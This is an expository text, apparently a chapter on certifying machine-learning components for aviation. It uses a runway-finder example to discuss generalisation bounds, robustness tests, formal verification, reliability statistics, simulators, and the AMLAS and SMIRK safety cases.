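Some recent bounds for image classifiers are no longer vacuous, though they are still loose. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) gives bounds for standard networks that sort photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 classes. One of them, ResNet-50, was wrong on 23.9% of test images, and the bound on its true error was 49.8%.

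Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, bound a network's error using a second model, called a surrogate, whose error is easier to bound. They count how often the two models disagree on unlabelled images. The network's error can't exceed the surrogate's error plus the rate of disagreement, so bounds on those two quantities give a bound on the network's error. For a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes (a task called CIFAR-10), the best bound was 17.4%, against a test error of 5.8%. An older type of bound, based on the size of the weights, was about 4 × 10²¹% for the same network.

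*Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) gives a bound on a network's error that comes within 8 percentage points of the test error on CIFAR-10. It uses a simple rule that labels each new image by a vote among the training images with the most similar values in the network's last hidden layer. The bound adds up how often this rule is wrong, how often the rule disagrees with the network, and how often the network's answers change after retraining with some data left out. A bound for ImageNet comes within 2.2 points, but it applies to the simple rule and not to a network's own classifier.

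*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also extends compression bounds to language models by compressing only the changes that the last stage of training made to the model.

The tightest of these bounds are less useful than they look because they depend on data held out of training. If Bazinet and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network got 5.8% of 10,000 held-out images wrong, a direct calculation would bound its error at about 6.4%, far below the 17.4% bound. A team with a large labelled test set has little reason to use a surrogate. The method is more useful when labels are scarce, because the team can measure disagreement without them.

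A tight bound doesn't necessarily explain why a network generalises. *Position* (2025), a critique of generalisation measures, examines a leading compression bound. The bound seems to depend mostly on the error that compression introduces, while the term meant to measure the network's complexity hardly changes with the amount of training data.

None of these results is close to what the runway finder needs. Its safety case allows 1 misleading approach in 100, so a bound 8 percentage points above the test error would be too high even if the network never failed a test. The bounds also apply only to the average error over the conditions in the data.

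The MLEAP project tried several bounds on its aviation systems. *MLEAP*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues' summary of the final report, says the bounds were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. Their behaviour also varied with the architecture, so results for one network were a poor guide to another. For some measures based on the size of the weights, networks with better scores tended to do worse on new data.

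The project recommends supplementing bounds with other analysis, including simulation, a study of the error distribution, and conformal prediction. With conformal prediction, the runway finder would draw a region around each corner instead of marking a single point. The team would use fresh labelled images to set the size of the region so that it contains the true corner in, say, 99% of cases. This guarantee also holds only on average, and only if the images resemble those in service.

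LM-04 may still be worth keeping as a prediction. Under LM-14, the team checks LM-04's bound against the test set. An error above the bound strongly suggests that the training and test data came from different conditions.

### Disturbing the input

The simplest way to test robustness is to alter the test images and measure the error again. The runway finder's team might add camera noise, blur or fog, in amounts that could occur within the ODD. Suppose the network's output is misleading on 0.2% of approaches with sharp images, 0.3% with slight blur and 6% with heavy blur. The team would then have reason to limit how far out of focus the camera may be.

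Random noise is unlikely to produce the most harmful change, so an adversarial search looks for it deliberately. The search uses the network's weights to work out how to alter each pixel so that the predicted corner moves as far as possible, makes a small change in that direction and repeats. Searches often restart from many random points because one attempt can get stuck. If the search finds a harmful image, the claim of robustness is false for that image, but a harmful change may still exist even if the search finds none.

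EASA suggests adding the harmful images to the training data and retraining. The team then needs fresh images to check whether the network has become more robust.

Durand and colleagues doubt that anyone will attack a camera's view of a whole airport, though small variations occur in normal flight. They point out that pixel noise is a poor model of changes in brightness or scale. For the runway finder, searching over sun angles and fog densities in a good simulator would probably be more useful than searching over individual pixels.

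### Proving a property for every input

Formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a region, including inputs nobody has tested. Most of these proofs follow the range of possible values through the network, layer by layer. Many networks are built from ReLU neurons, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero.

Consider a toy network whose input x is between 0 and 1. One neuron computes a = ReLU(x), another computes b = ReLU(x − 0.5), and the output is y = a − b. The team wants to prove that y never exceeds 0.75. The crudest method bounds each neuron separately. Since a is between 0 and 1, and b is between 0 and 0.5, it shows only that y is at most 1. This bound is too loose to settle the question, because a can't be 1 while b is 0. The tool then splits the range at 0.5. When x is at most 0.5, b is 0, so y = x and is at most 0.5.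 When x is above 0.5, y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5, so the property is true for every x.

Real networks are harder to verify because each neuron that could be on or off may double the number of cases. The standard example is ACAS Xu, the drone collision-avoidance system that MLEAP studied. Each of the small networks that replace its lookup tables has 300 ReLU neurons, so there could be up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. Verification tools therefore rely on approximations that rule out most cases at once. One standard property is that, within stated ranges of distance and speed, a network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards the drone.

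Each ACAS Xu network has only five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft and the two speeds, so a team can divide the full range of inputs into regions and try to prove a property for each one. An image has thousands of inputs, so proofs about images are usually local: they cover small changes to one particular image. A proof might show that changing each pixel by at most one brightness level never alters the network's answer. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, that covers more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵ images, but they all look the same to a person. If the original image shows a runway, the proof wouldn't cover an image of the same runway in the rain.

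An annual competition gives a good idea of the sizes that verification tools now attempt. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list the networks, including these:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Rules about the advice in whole ranges of encounters |
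| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Tiny changes to an image don't change its class |
| Estimates of the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | Limits on how the estimate responds to its inputs |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Tiny changes to an image don't change its class |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | About 150,000 | Changes to one pixel, several or all of them don't change the class |

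The organisers set these problems, and the tools don't solve all of them. Proofs over a whole operating range are realistic for networks about the size of ACAS Xu's. For image networks with a few million parameters, a team may get local proofs around some of its test images but can't count on one for every image. The largest network was in a track for benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants voted for.

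EASA and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA* (2023) concluded that formal verification tools had to scale better before they could handle models with many inputs. Durand and colleagues went further and rejected them as slow and limited to small networks of a few simple types. The leading tool now accepts transformers and many other types, but size remains a problem. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call neural network verification an open problem.

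A proof about a camera system can be more than local. To verify a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images, one group of researchers joined it to a second network that generates the images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The combined network has only four inputs, so a proof can cover a whole range of positions. The runway finder's team could try the same approach, but the proof would apply only to generated images, so the team would need separate evidence that real runways look like them.

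The verification tools can be wrong too. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. A safety case that relies on a proof therefore needs some evidence that the tool is reliable, such as agreement with a second tool.

Galibert and colleagues take a similar view of formal methods. Robustness proofs are mostly local, except for systems with few inputs, and few tools can handle large networks. They consider statistical tests suitable for measuring bias, variance and stability, but proving that a system can never reach a dangerous state requires formal methods. Field trials and expert judgement are practical but give less confidence. They recommend combining the methods, which makes sense for the runway finder. The team could test disturbances across the whole ODD, run adversarial searches around the worst results, and use formal proofs only for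 a few important images.

### What explanations add

An engineer can read the code of ordinary software to find out why it produced an answer. Explanation methods are meant to provide some of this information for a neural network. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affected the output. Other methods show which patterns a layer responds to, or approximate the network near one input with a simpler model. EASA wants explanations to strengthen the link between input and output, expose remaining bias and help show that the network has no unintended behaviour (EXP-02).

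Suppose saliency maps show that the runway finder relies heavily on the lights beside the runway. It may then fail at airports without lights, even if its average score is excellent. The team can test whether this possible defeater is real by editing the lights out of some test images and measuring how far the predicted corners move.

A map that highlights the runway is much weaker evidence. It covers only one image, and the network may use the right part of the image in the wrong way. The mapping method may also be unreliable. The team can check this by applying the method to a network with random weights. If the map looks much the same, the method reveals little about what the original network learned.

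Durand and colleagues consider explanations unnecessary for certification, because what matters is how the whole system performs. They accept that explanations can help with debugging and accident investigations. EASA considers explanations impractical unless learning assurance has already established confidence in the network. Durand and colleagues would probably be right if the tests covered every condition that matters, but nobody can list all those conditions, and an explanation may reveal one that the team missed. Explanations are therefore most useful for finding gaps in the other evidence, and they are a poor substitute for it.

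### Why the converted model needs its own evidence

All the evidence so far could be about the trained model, but the aircraft uses the inference model, the version converted to run on its own computer. Cima and colleagues consider it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold after the conversion. Rounding the weights or using a different mathematical library can change the model's output. EASA therefore asks the team to assess the differences between the training computer and the aircraft's computer (IMP-07), unless it does all its verification on the aircraft's computer. The team must also repeat the stability and robustness tests on the inference model (IMP-09 and IMP-10).

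Durand and colleagues accept rounding if the conversion gives the same result every time and the team measures final performance on the inference model. This works for test scores, but a team that has spent weeks on the trained model may not want to repeat all that work on the inference model.

Bazinet and colleagues' method can help here because it also bounds how much worse a rounded copy can be than the original. For two language models that classified product reviews, the bound was about 2 percentage points with weights stored in 4 bits. Rounding to 2 bits caused a large loss of performance. A 2-point loss would be too much for the runway finder. But comparing the two versions needs no labels, so the team could run both on recorded flights. If their outputs never differed by more than the permitted 0.2 pixels on 4,600 independent approaches, the team could be 99% confident that they would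 differ by more than that on fewer than 1 approach in 1,000.

Formal proofs are harder to carry over. Many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but computers round at every step. Ladner and colleagues found no complete solution to this when they revised the competition's rules, because an input very close to a limit can pass on one computer and fail on another. The runway finder's team could leave a margin by proving that a corner stays within 3.8 pixels of its true position, so that the permitted 0.2 pixels of conversion error keeps it within 4. But the proof covers every image in a region, so the 0.2-pixel limit must also hold for every image, and tests on recorded flights can't establish that. The alternative is to verify the inference model directly, with a tool that accounts for the rounding on the aircraft's computer.

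## What can tests prove about behaviour in use?

The runway finder's team knows how the network behaved on 400 test approaches, but the safety case makes claims about approaches nobody has flown yet. If failures are fairly common, the team can use simple statistics to infer future behaviour from the test results. Showing that failures are very rare, when the safety case requires it, would take more tests than the team could run, so it needs other evidence as well.

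### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of its trials, and the trials are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the odds for the next. The chance of passing one trial is 1 − p, and the chance of passing all n is (1 − p)ⁿ. To put a limit on p, engineers find the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

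p ≈ 3/n

A higher failure rate would make a clean run even less likely, so the team can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this rule to surgeons who report operations without complications, and state it for n above 30.

| Claim | Clean trials needed | Where a claim of this size appears |
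|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | The runway finder's network, and its pilots |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | The runway finder's monitor |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | Failure to detect the runway, in Durand and colleagues' illustrative hazard table |
| Below 1 in 10 million | 30 million | Target for a Hazardous failure, per flight hour |
| Below 1 in a billion | 3 billion | Target for a Catastrophic failure, per flight hour |

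The runway finder's test runs without failures are all long enough, at 400 approaches for the network, 5,000 for the monitor and 500 for the pilots. A single failure in a run would change the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so the team would need nearly 60% more trials to support the same claim.

### Failures too rare to test for

Testing the whole system directly against its target would take 30 million flight hours without a failure. A hundred aircraft each flying 1,000 hours a year would need 300 years.

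In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli at NASA did this kind of calculation for a stricter target, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. A system that only just met it would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before failing. That is over a million years for one copy, and even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

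They also considered the popular shortcut of fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% over the first few fixes. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years, because the most frequent bugs tend to be found first and the remaining ones hardly ever appear.

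Littlewood and Strigini (1993) found a similar limit in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. An assessor who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and then sees 1,000 hours without a failure, should give the system a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours. To give it the same chance of lasting another billion hours, the assessor would first have to see a billion hours without a failure.

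Littlewood and Strigini argue that such extreme targets are necessary. Even at one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one failure over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems. This seems right, so the gap between the target and what testing can show is a real problem.

### Letting earlier evidence count

Aircraft makers certify software without testing it for 300 years, so they must be relying on something besides tests. Conservative Bayesian inference is an attempt to include this other evidence in the calculation. An assessor states only the beliefs that the earlier evidence justifies, such as 90% confidence that the software has no dangerous faults. Many sets of more detailed beliefs are consistent with that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic prediction. *Toward a Formalism for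 Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced the method.

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, apply it to aircraft. Let P be the probability that the software has no faults that matter, in which case it never fails. Otherwise it fails on each flight with some probability q. The chance of n flights without a failure is

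P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ

The chance that every flight is clean never falls below P, the probability that the system cannot fail, however many flights there are. The assessor doesn't know q, the chance of failure per flight if the system can fail, so the method updates on the clean test flights and then uses the q that gives the lowest prediction. With P at 90% and 1,000 clean test flights, the chance that the next 10,000 flights are also clean is at least 93%. Littlewood and Strigini's assessor, who starts with no opinion, could claim only 9%.

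Rushby and colleagues think this explains how certification works in practice. When an aircraft type enters service, the certification authority needs confidence only in a small fleet's first few months of operation. A clean record over that period then supports a prediction for a larger fleet over the next few months.

The reply depends heavily on P. For conventional software, the 90% might come from the record of earlier programs developed to the same standard. Learned components have no such record. The runway finder's network also can't be fault-free in this sense, because it is wrong on 0.5% of images. The team could instead claim that the whole system very probably misleads pilots less than once in 10 million approaches, and the arithmetic would hardly change for the first 10,000 flights. But that claim is close to the one the team was trying to establish.

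In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) similarly accept that earlier knowledge about driverless cars helps a lot if the design justifies strong expectations of safety before road testing begins.

The method can require more testing if the earlier evidence is weak. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider an assessor who wants 99% confidence that a program's next 46 uses will succeed. An ordinary Bayesian calculation that treats every failure rate as equally likely requires 4,602 failure-free uses. If the assessor commits to only a few features of those prior beliefs, the conservative calculation requires about 47,000. With some prior beliefs, no number of later successes is enough after a single failure.

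The calculation also assumes that the tests match real use and that the software doesn't change. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), testing supports a reliability claim only if the tests used the same version of the software. Retraining a network produces a new version, so the team would need a separate argument for carrying over the old results.

### Video frames are not separate trials

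The zero-failure rule requires independent trials, but consecutive video frames are nearly identical. If a network handled 30,000 independent frames without an error, the result would support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. The same result on consecutive frames is weaker evidence.

Salako and Zhao's *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) uses a model in which λ is the probability that one failure follows another, so failures come in runs with an average length of 1/(1 − λ). For a given failure rate, longer runs mean fewer separate occasions on which a failure could have started, so n clean trials provide only about as much evidence as n(1 − λ) independent ones. If λ is 0.98, the average run lasts 50 frames, which is a whole approach for the runway finder. The 30,000 frames then count as 600 independent trials, and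 the claim weakens from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200.

Counting approaches instead of frames helps, but approaches can be alike too. Suppose the runway finder's 400 test approaches come from 40 airports, ten at each, and the correlation between results at the same airport is 0.5. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the effective number of trials:

400 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 73

The limit on the failure rate rises to 3/73, or about 4%, so the test no longer supports the claim of 1 in 100. A team that saw no failures can't measure this correlation directly, but it could measure how far the predicted corners are from the true ones and check whether those smaller errors cluster by airport.

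Salako and Zhao also found that a very long clean run can reduce confidence. An ordinary system with a failure rate of 1 in 20,000 would almost certainly fail at least once in a million independent trials. A worse system could pass a million trials that all repeated the same easy case. So an assessor who suspects even slightly that the tests are alike, and doesn't think the software could be perfect, should become more suspicious as the clean run goes on. The sensible response is to vary the tests instead of adding more of the same.

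### Other ways to break the rule

Reusing a test set also breaks the rule, because the team gets several chances to pass by luck. A network that misleads on 1 approach in 100 has about a 5% chance of passing 300 approaches. If a team tests 20 such networks and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. Networks tested on the same approaches tend to pass or fail together, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 5%. If the team chooses all 20 networks before testing, it can correct for this by roughly doubling the number of approaches, but the correction doesn't help once developers have used the test results to retrain.

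Clean results also lose value when the conditions change. In a driverless-vehicle example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 200 clean scenarios in the new conditions give a conservative confidence of 84%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old conditions raises this to only 90%, and the benefit levels off as more are added. Even that gain requires some confidence that the vehicle will do no worse in the new conditions.

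Trials of a monitor need to count both missed hazards and false alarms. The runway finder's monitor caught all 5,000 simulated misleading approaches, but a monitor that switched the guidance off on every approach would have caught them too. The team needs the false alarm rate partly because pilots learn to ignore a system that keeps switching itself off. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examine a car's safety monitor, which can intervene needlessly or fail to intervene when it should. If the log records a failure but not which kind, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even while trying to be cautious.

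### From a wrong image to an accident

The runway finder's network is wrong on 0.5% of images, but the position software smooths over isolated errors, so the danger comes from consecutive errors. The error rate per image alone therefore doesn't establish the accident rate per flight.

Suppose the network can mislead the pilot only by getting at least ten images in a row wrong. If errors are independent, the chance that it gets any particular ten images wrong is 0.005¹⁰, or about 1 in 10²³. But if each error has a 90% chance of being followed by another, about 1 approach in 100 contains such a run. The error rate per image is 0.5% in both cases, so the team can't use it to calculate the rate of misleading approaches. Instead, the team has to run the network and the smoothing software together on whole approaches.

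The monitor also checks that the images resemble those the network was built for, which Cima and colleagues call an essential prerequisite for guaranteeing performance on new data. A second camera could add another protection. If a pilot follows misleading guidance, someone may still notice in time to climb away and avoid an accident. The runway finder's safety case does not rely on this, which is one of the few places where it has some margin.

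Multiplying the results from these stages lets 5,900 trials replace 30 million. This reduction depends on the safety case's assumption about hard approaches, which does not hold in low sun.

### When protections fail together

Butler and Finelli show how much a reliability estimate can depend on whether failures are independent. In their example, three versions of a program run once a second and vote on the answer, and each version fails on one run in a million. If the versions fail independently, two or more fail together about once in 100 million hours. If they don't, the system's probability of failure could be as high as 1 in 100 per hour. A long test of the combined system may not show whether the versions fail independently. If joint failures happened once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal none.

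Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Versions can fail together because of copied mistakes, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that this can happen even if their developers share nothing, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose two networks each fail on 1 approach in 100. If all approaches were equally hard, both networks would fail on 1 in 10,000. But suppose 10% of approaches are hard, and each network fails on 10% of those and on none of the rest. Each still fails on 1 in 100 overall, but both fail on 10% × 10% × 10%, or 1 in 1,000.

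The team can multiply the protections' failure rates without assuming independence if it tests each protection only on cases that got past the earlier ones. The monitor's rate would come from approaches on which the network was misleading, and the pilots' rate from those the monitor then missed. These cases are hard to find. If the runway finder's claims are right, only 1 approach in 100,000 gets past both the network and the monitor, so a trial with 500 of them would need 50 million approaches. In practice, the team has to create them in a simulator.

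### Evidence for the simulator

A simulator seems to remove the limit on testing. If a simulated landing approach takes one second of computer time, 100 computers can run 30 million in three and a half days. The simulator also provides the runway's exact position, so nobody has to mark it in the images. Simulation helps much less with the pilots' part of the case, because pilots can't be sped up.

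Durand and colleagues save further effort with a statistical method that concentrates simulated approaches in conditions where failure looks likely, then corrects the result for how often those conditions occur. They also say that teams should validate any simulator with flight tests.

The true failure rate is the rate of failures that the simulator can reproduce plus the rate of those that it can't. Running 30 million simulated approaches without a failure limits only the first rate, to 1 in 10 million. If the team also has 3,000 real approaches without a failure, those limit the total to 1 in 1,000, so failures missing from the simulator could still happen almost that often. Any claim of a total rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million depends on an argument that the simulator leaves out nothing important.

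The team could support that argument by recreating real approaches in the simulator, with the same runway, weather and sun position, and comparing the network's corner errors on the real and simulated images. It isn't enough for the images to look alike to a person, because the network may react to details that people ignore. The recreated approaches should include some where the network failed in flight. If the network succeeds on the simulated versions, the simulator lacks whatever caused the failures.

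The team needs separate evidence that conditions occur as often in simulation as in reality, and that pilots behave in the simulator as they normally would. A pilot in a simulator trial may expect something to go wrong and watch the runway more closely than usual. The University of York's guidance on robotics and autonomous systems, *Verification of the learned model*, warns that the assumptions people make about the environment to create usable models are hard to specify and verify.

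Simulation can also affect how a team scores real trials. If a monitor intervenes and the aircraft lands safely, nobody sees what would have happened without the intervention. Someone has to reconstruct it, and Salako and Muhammad (2026) note that the result depends on the model used.

Simulators are more reliable for finding failures than for ruling them out. If the network fails on a simulated approach, the team can check the same conditions in flight, and a false alarm does little harm. A run without failures is evidence about behaviour in flight only to the extent that the simulator matches real conditions.

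### Testing against the wrong requirement

All these methods count failures to meet a requirement, so they belong to verification. If the requirement is wrong, a system may meet it on 30 million flights and still reliably do the wrong thing.

The network must place each runway corner within four pixels of its true position. If each pixel covers 0.02 degrees, the limit is 0.08 degrees. On a 3-degree glide slope, a vertical error of that size moves the apparent start of the runway by about 53 metres when the aircraft is 2 km away, and by about 13 metres at 500 metres. Both errors are within the test's limit. Whether 13 metres is tolerable just before landing depends on the length of the runway, what lies in front of it and how much time the pilot has to correct. The team has to settle that with calculations, flight trials and pilots' judgement, and might replace the single limit with one that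 varies with distance.

Validation can't become entirely mathematical. The textbook chapter *Verification and Validation (V&V)* describes the idea of what software is intended to do as informal, and says it must partly remain so. Engineers capture as much of it as they can in the requirements, but someone still has to notice what the requirements leave out, such as displaced thresholds.

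## How are data, model and test evidence joined in one case?

By now the runway finder's team would have a report on its images, another on its network and several on its tests. Each could be accurate and still not fit with the rest. The data report might cover only European runways while the safety assessment assumes runways worldwide, or a test might use a looser limit than the one in the requirement it is supposed to check.

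Teams use AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, to join data, model and test evidence into a safety case for one learned component. They follow its six stages while they build the component. Each stage has an argument pattern, which is a GSN argument with blanks to fill in. The top claim of the first pattern is that a component meets its safety requirements in its stated environment, with blanks for the component, the requirements and the environment.

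Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out 17 activities in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) have 18 in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, after rewriting the last stage to start with the team's assumptions about the hardware and software the model will run on. They point out that argument patterns save effort and spread good practice, but that reusing an argument where it doesn't fit can be dangerous.

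### The six stages

| Stage | What the team does | What goes in | What comes out | What the argument claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decides which safety requirements the component must meet | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | Safety requirements for the component | The component meets these requirements in its stated environment |
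| 2. Requirements | Rewrites them as measurable requirements for a model, and validates the result | The component's requirements; descriptions of the system and environment | Machine-learning safety requirements; validation results | The new requirements keep the intent of the old ones, and the model meets them |
| 3. Data | Writes data requirements, then collects and checks the data | Machine-learning safety requirements | Data requirements and the reasons for them; three data sets; a log; validation results | The data are sufficient |
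| 4. Learning | Trains candidate models and selects one | Machine-learning safety requirements; development and internal test data | The model; a development log; internal test results | The team developed the model suitably, and it passes the internal tests |
| 5. Verification | Tests the model on new data and may prove some properties | The model; verification data; machine-learning safety requirements | Verification results; a justification of the verification data | The model meets each safety requirement |
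| 6. Deployment | Checks the real platform and tests the component in the system | The model; descriptions of the system and environment | An assumptions log; a platform specification and validation report; a test plan and results | The deployed component still meets its safety requirements |

Each stage also starts with its own blank argument pattern and ends with a completed argument. The stages form a loop, so if verification fails, the team may have to go back to the data or even to the requirements.

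AMLAS divides data a little differently from EASA. Its development data includes what EASA calls the training and validation sets, and its verification data corresponds to EASA's test set. AMLAS adds an internal test set, which developers can use to compare finished candidates and decide whether to train again. This lets them check their progress while saving the verification data for the final test.

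The whole argument depends on a Stage 1 assumption that the system's safety engineers have given the component the right requirements. AMLAS leaves the wider system's safety case to support that assumption. The runway finder's team could therefore complete all six stages for its network without discovering that low sun also dazzles the pilot. York has a separate method, SACE, for the safety of the whole autonomous system.

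### Following a hazard down to a test

Traceability joins the evidence in one case by letting a reader follow a hazard to a requirement, then to the data and the test results. Picardi and colleagues, whose patterns were an early version of AMLAS, give the example of a medical system that has to recognise conditions in scans from UK hospitals. Those hospitals use four models of MRI scanner, so the data must include scans from all four, and the evidence is that the training set does. A reviewer who sees these steps together will probably ask how many scans came from each scanner model and whether the test set also includes all four.

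Paterson and colleagues take a stop-sign detector for a self-driving car through the whole process. The hazard is that the car misses a stop sign and drives into a junction. The engineers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. They then estimate how many signs the car will pass, how many video frames it will get of each one, and how far away it must recognise a sign to stop comfortably. From these figures they derive a requirement to detect a stop sign, in the right place, in 95% of frames when the sign is within 80 metres. Two other requirements limit false detections to less than 1% per frame and errors in the sign's position to 1.2 metres.

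In Stage 2, the engineers replace these three requirements with a single score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which the model must reach across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, daylight, damage to the sign and objects in front of it. Stage 3 requires images of every combination of these conditions that can occur. With four levels for each of the first three conditions and three for each of the others, there are up to 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations.

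In Stage 4, several trained models meet the requirements, and the team picks the one with the best balance between missed signs and false detections. In Stage 5, the team adds fog to the test images until the score falls below 0.90, and checks that this is more fog than the car should encounter. The car uses a lighter software library that stores the weights less precisely, so in Stage 6 the team repeats the tests on the car's computer.

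The step in Stage 2 doesn't work. For a single type of object, average precision is the area under a curve of precision (the share of detections that are right) against recall (the share of real signs that the model detects). A model that detected 90% of stop signs, located them perfectly and never gave a false detection would score 0.90 and pass. But it would miss the sign in 10% of frames, twice as many as the safety requirement allows. Paterson and colleagues say the team has to show that its threshold satisfies all three safety requirements, and this threshold evidently doesn't. They also list how to choose precise measures for safety requirements as one of the method's open questions.

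The data in their example don't quite match the requirements either. The car will drive in Britain, but the images were taken in Germany with a different camera. The team removes signs that don't apply in Britain and argues that the two cameras are comparable. There are also too few images of heavy rain, so the team adds synthetic ones, and the robustness claim then depends partly on how closely synthetic rain resembles real rain. The labelling staff were trained to mark partly hidden vehicles, although the requirement is about stop signs. This is probably a slip in the paper, but it is easier to notice when the requirement and its evidence are side by side.

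Stages 1 and 2 can be the hardest in practice. Paterson and colleagues report that they were for the AI Clinician, which recommends treatment for sepsis. Doctors, developers and safety engineers had to work out together which treatments would be unsafe and how the model's advice could lead to them.

### SMIRK, a complete published case

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a driving simulator. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete AMLAS case for the system's learned component, along with the code and 185 GB of data. They believe they were the first people outside AMLAS's developers to apply it in full.

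SMIRK's radar detects objects that the car is on course to hit within four seconds. When it detects one, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network checks whether the object resembles the training data, and a set of rules rejects impossible results, such as pedestrians in mid-air. If the object passes all these checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

The ODD is deliberately small. It covers single-lane country roads on a clear day, with the sun overhead, no other traffic and a top speed of 70 km/h. There is at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h.

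The team identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, in which case the driver can still brake, or it might brake for something that isn't a pedestrian ("ghost braking"), which the driver cannot counteract. The team used these hazards and earlier research to derive limits on missed and false detections.

The team made the data by running 616 scenarios for each of eight simulated people, varying their speed, direction and distance from the car. It also ran 100 scenarios with simple shapes, such as cones and cubes, to represent objects other than pedestrians. The training data contained three adults in casual or business clothes, plus some images of cylinders and empty roads. The verification data contained a woman in business clothes, a child, a road worker, cubes and pyramids, none of which were in the training data. Engineers from a company that had not developed the network ran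 the verification tests. The table shows the main results, with and without the check for unfamiliar objects.

| Requirement | Limit | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% of images | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% of images | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections within 80 m | At most 0.1% of images | 0.21% | 0.015% |
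| Sequences of five frames with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% of sequences | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network also had to locate pedestrians to within 50 cm, and its largest error was about 13 cm. A detection counted as false if its box overlapped too little with the true one, even if the box contained part of a real pedestrian. Many of the false detections were of distant children, for whom braking would have been right, so the rate of false detections is not the rate of ghost braking.

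For the system tests, the team chose 25 of the 2,430 possible pedestrian scenarios, which together covered every pair of conditions. SMIRK braked in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, which hardly slowed before the impact. Both collisions count as passes because the tests only required SMIRK to brake. SMIRK also never braked for a geometric shape.

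### What a reader can find by joining the parts

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but their documents give different limits for one of them. The requirement is that 99% of five-frame sequences have no more than one miss, which allows 1% to fail, but the test report allows 3%. With the check on, 2.3% fail, which is within the test limit but above the required one. With the check off, SMIRK meets this requirement but makes too many false detections, so neither version meets every requirement as written. A limit of 3% might be safe enough, but someone would have to justify it from the hazard.

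The check also makes the system miss more pedestrians, which is hard to see in any single table. It cut false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23, but raised the number of images with a missed pedestrian from 210 to 2,972. All 2,762 extra misses were within 50 metres of the car, and 2,546 of them involved the road worker. Without the check, the network missed the road worker in only 54 of about 67,600 images.

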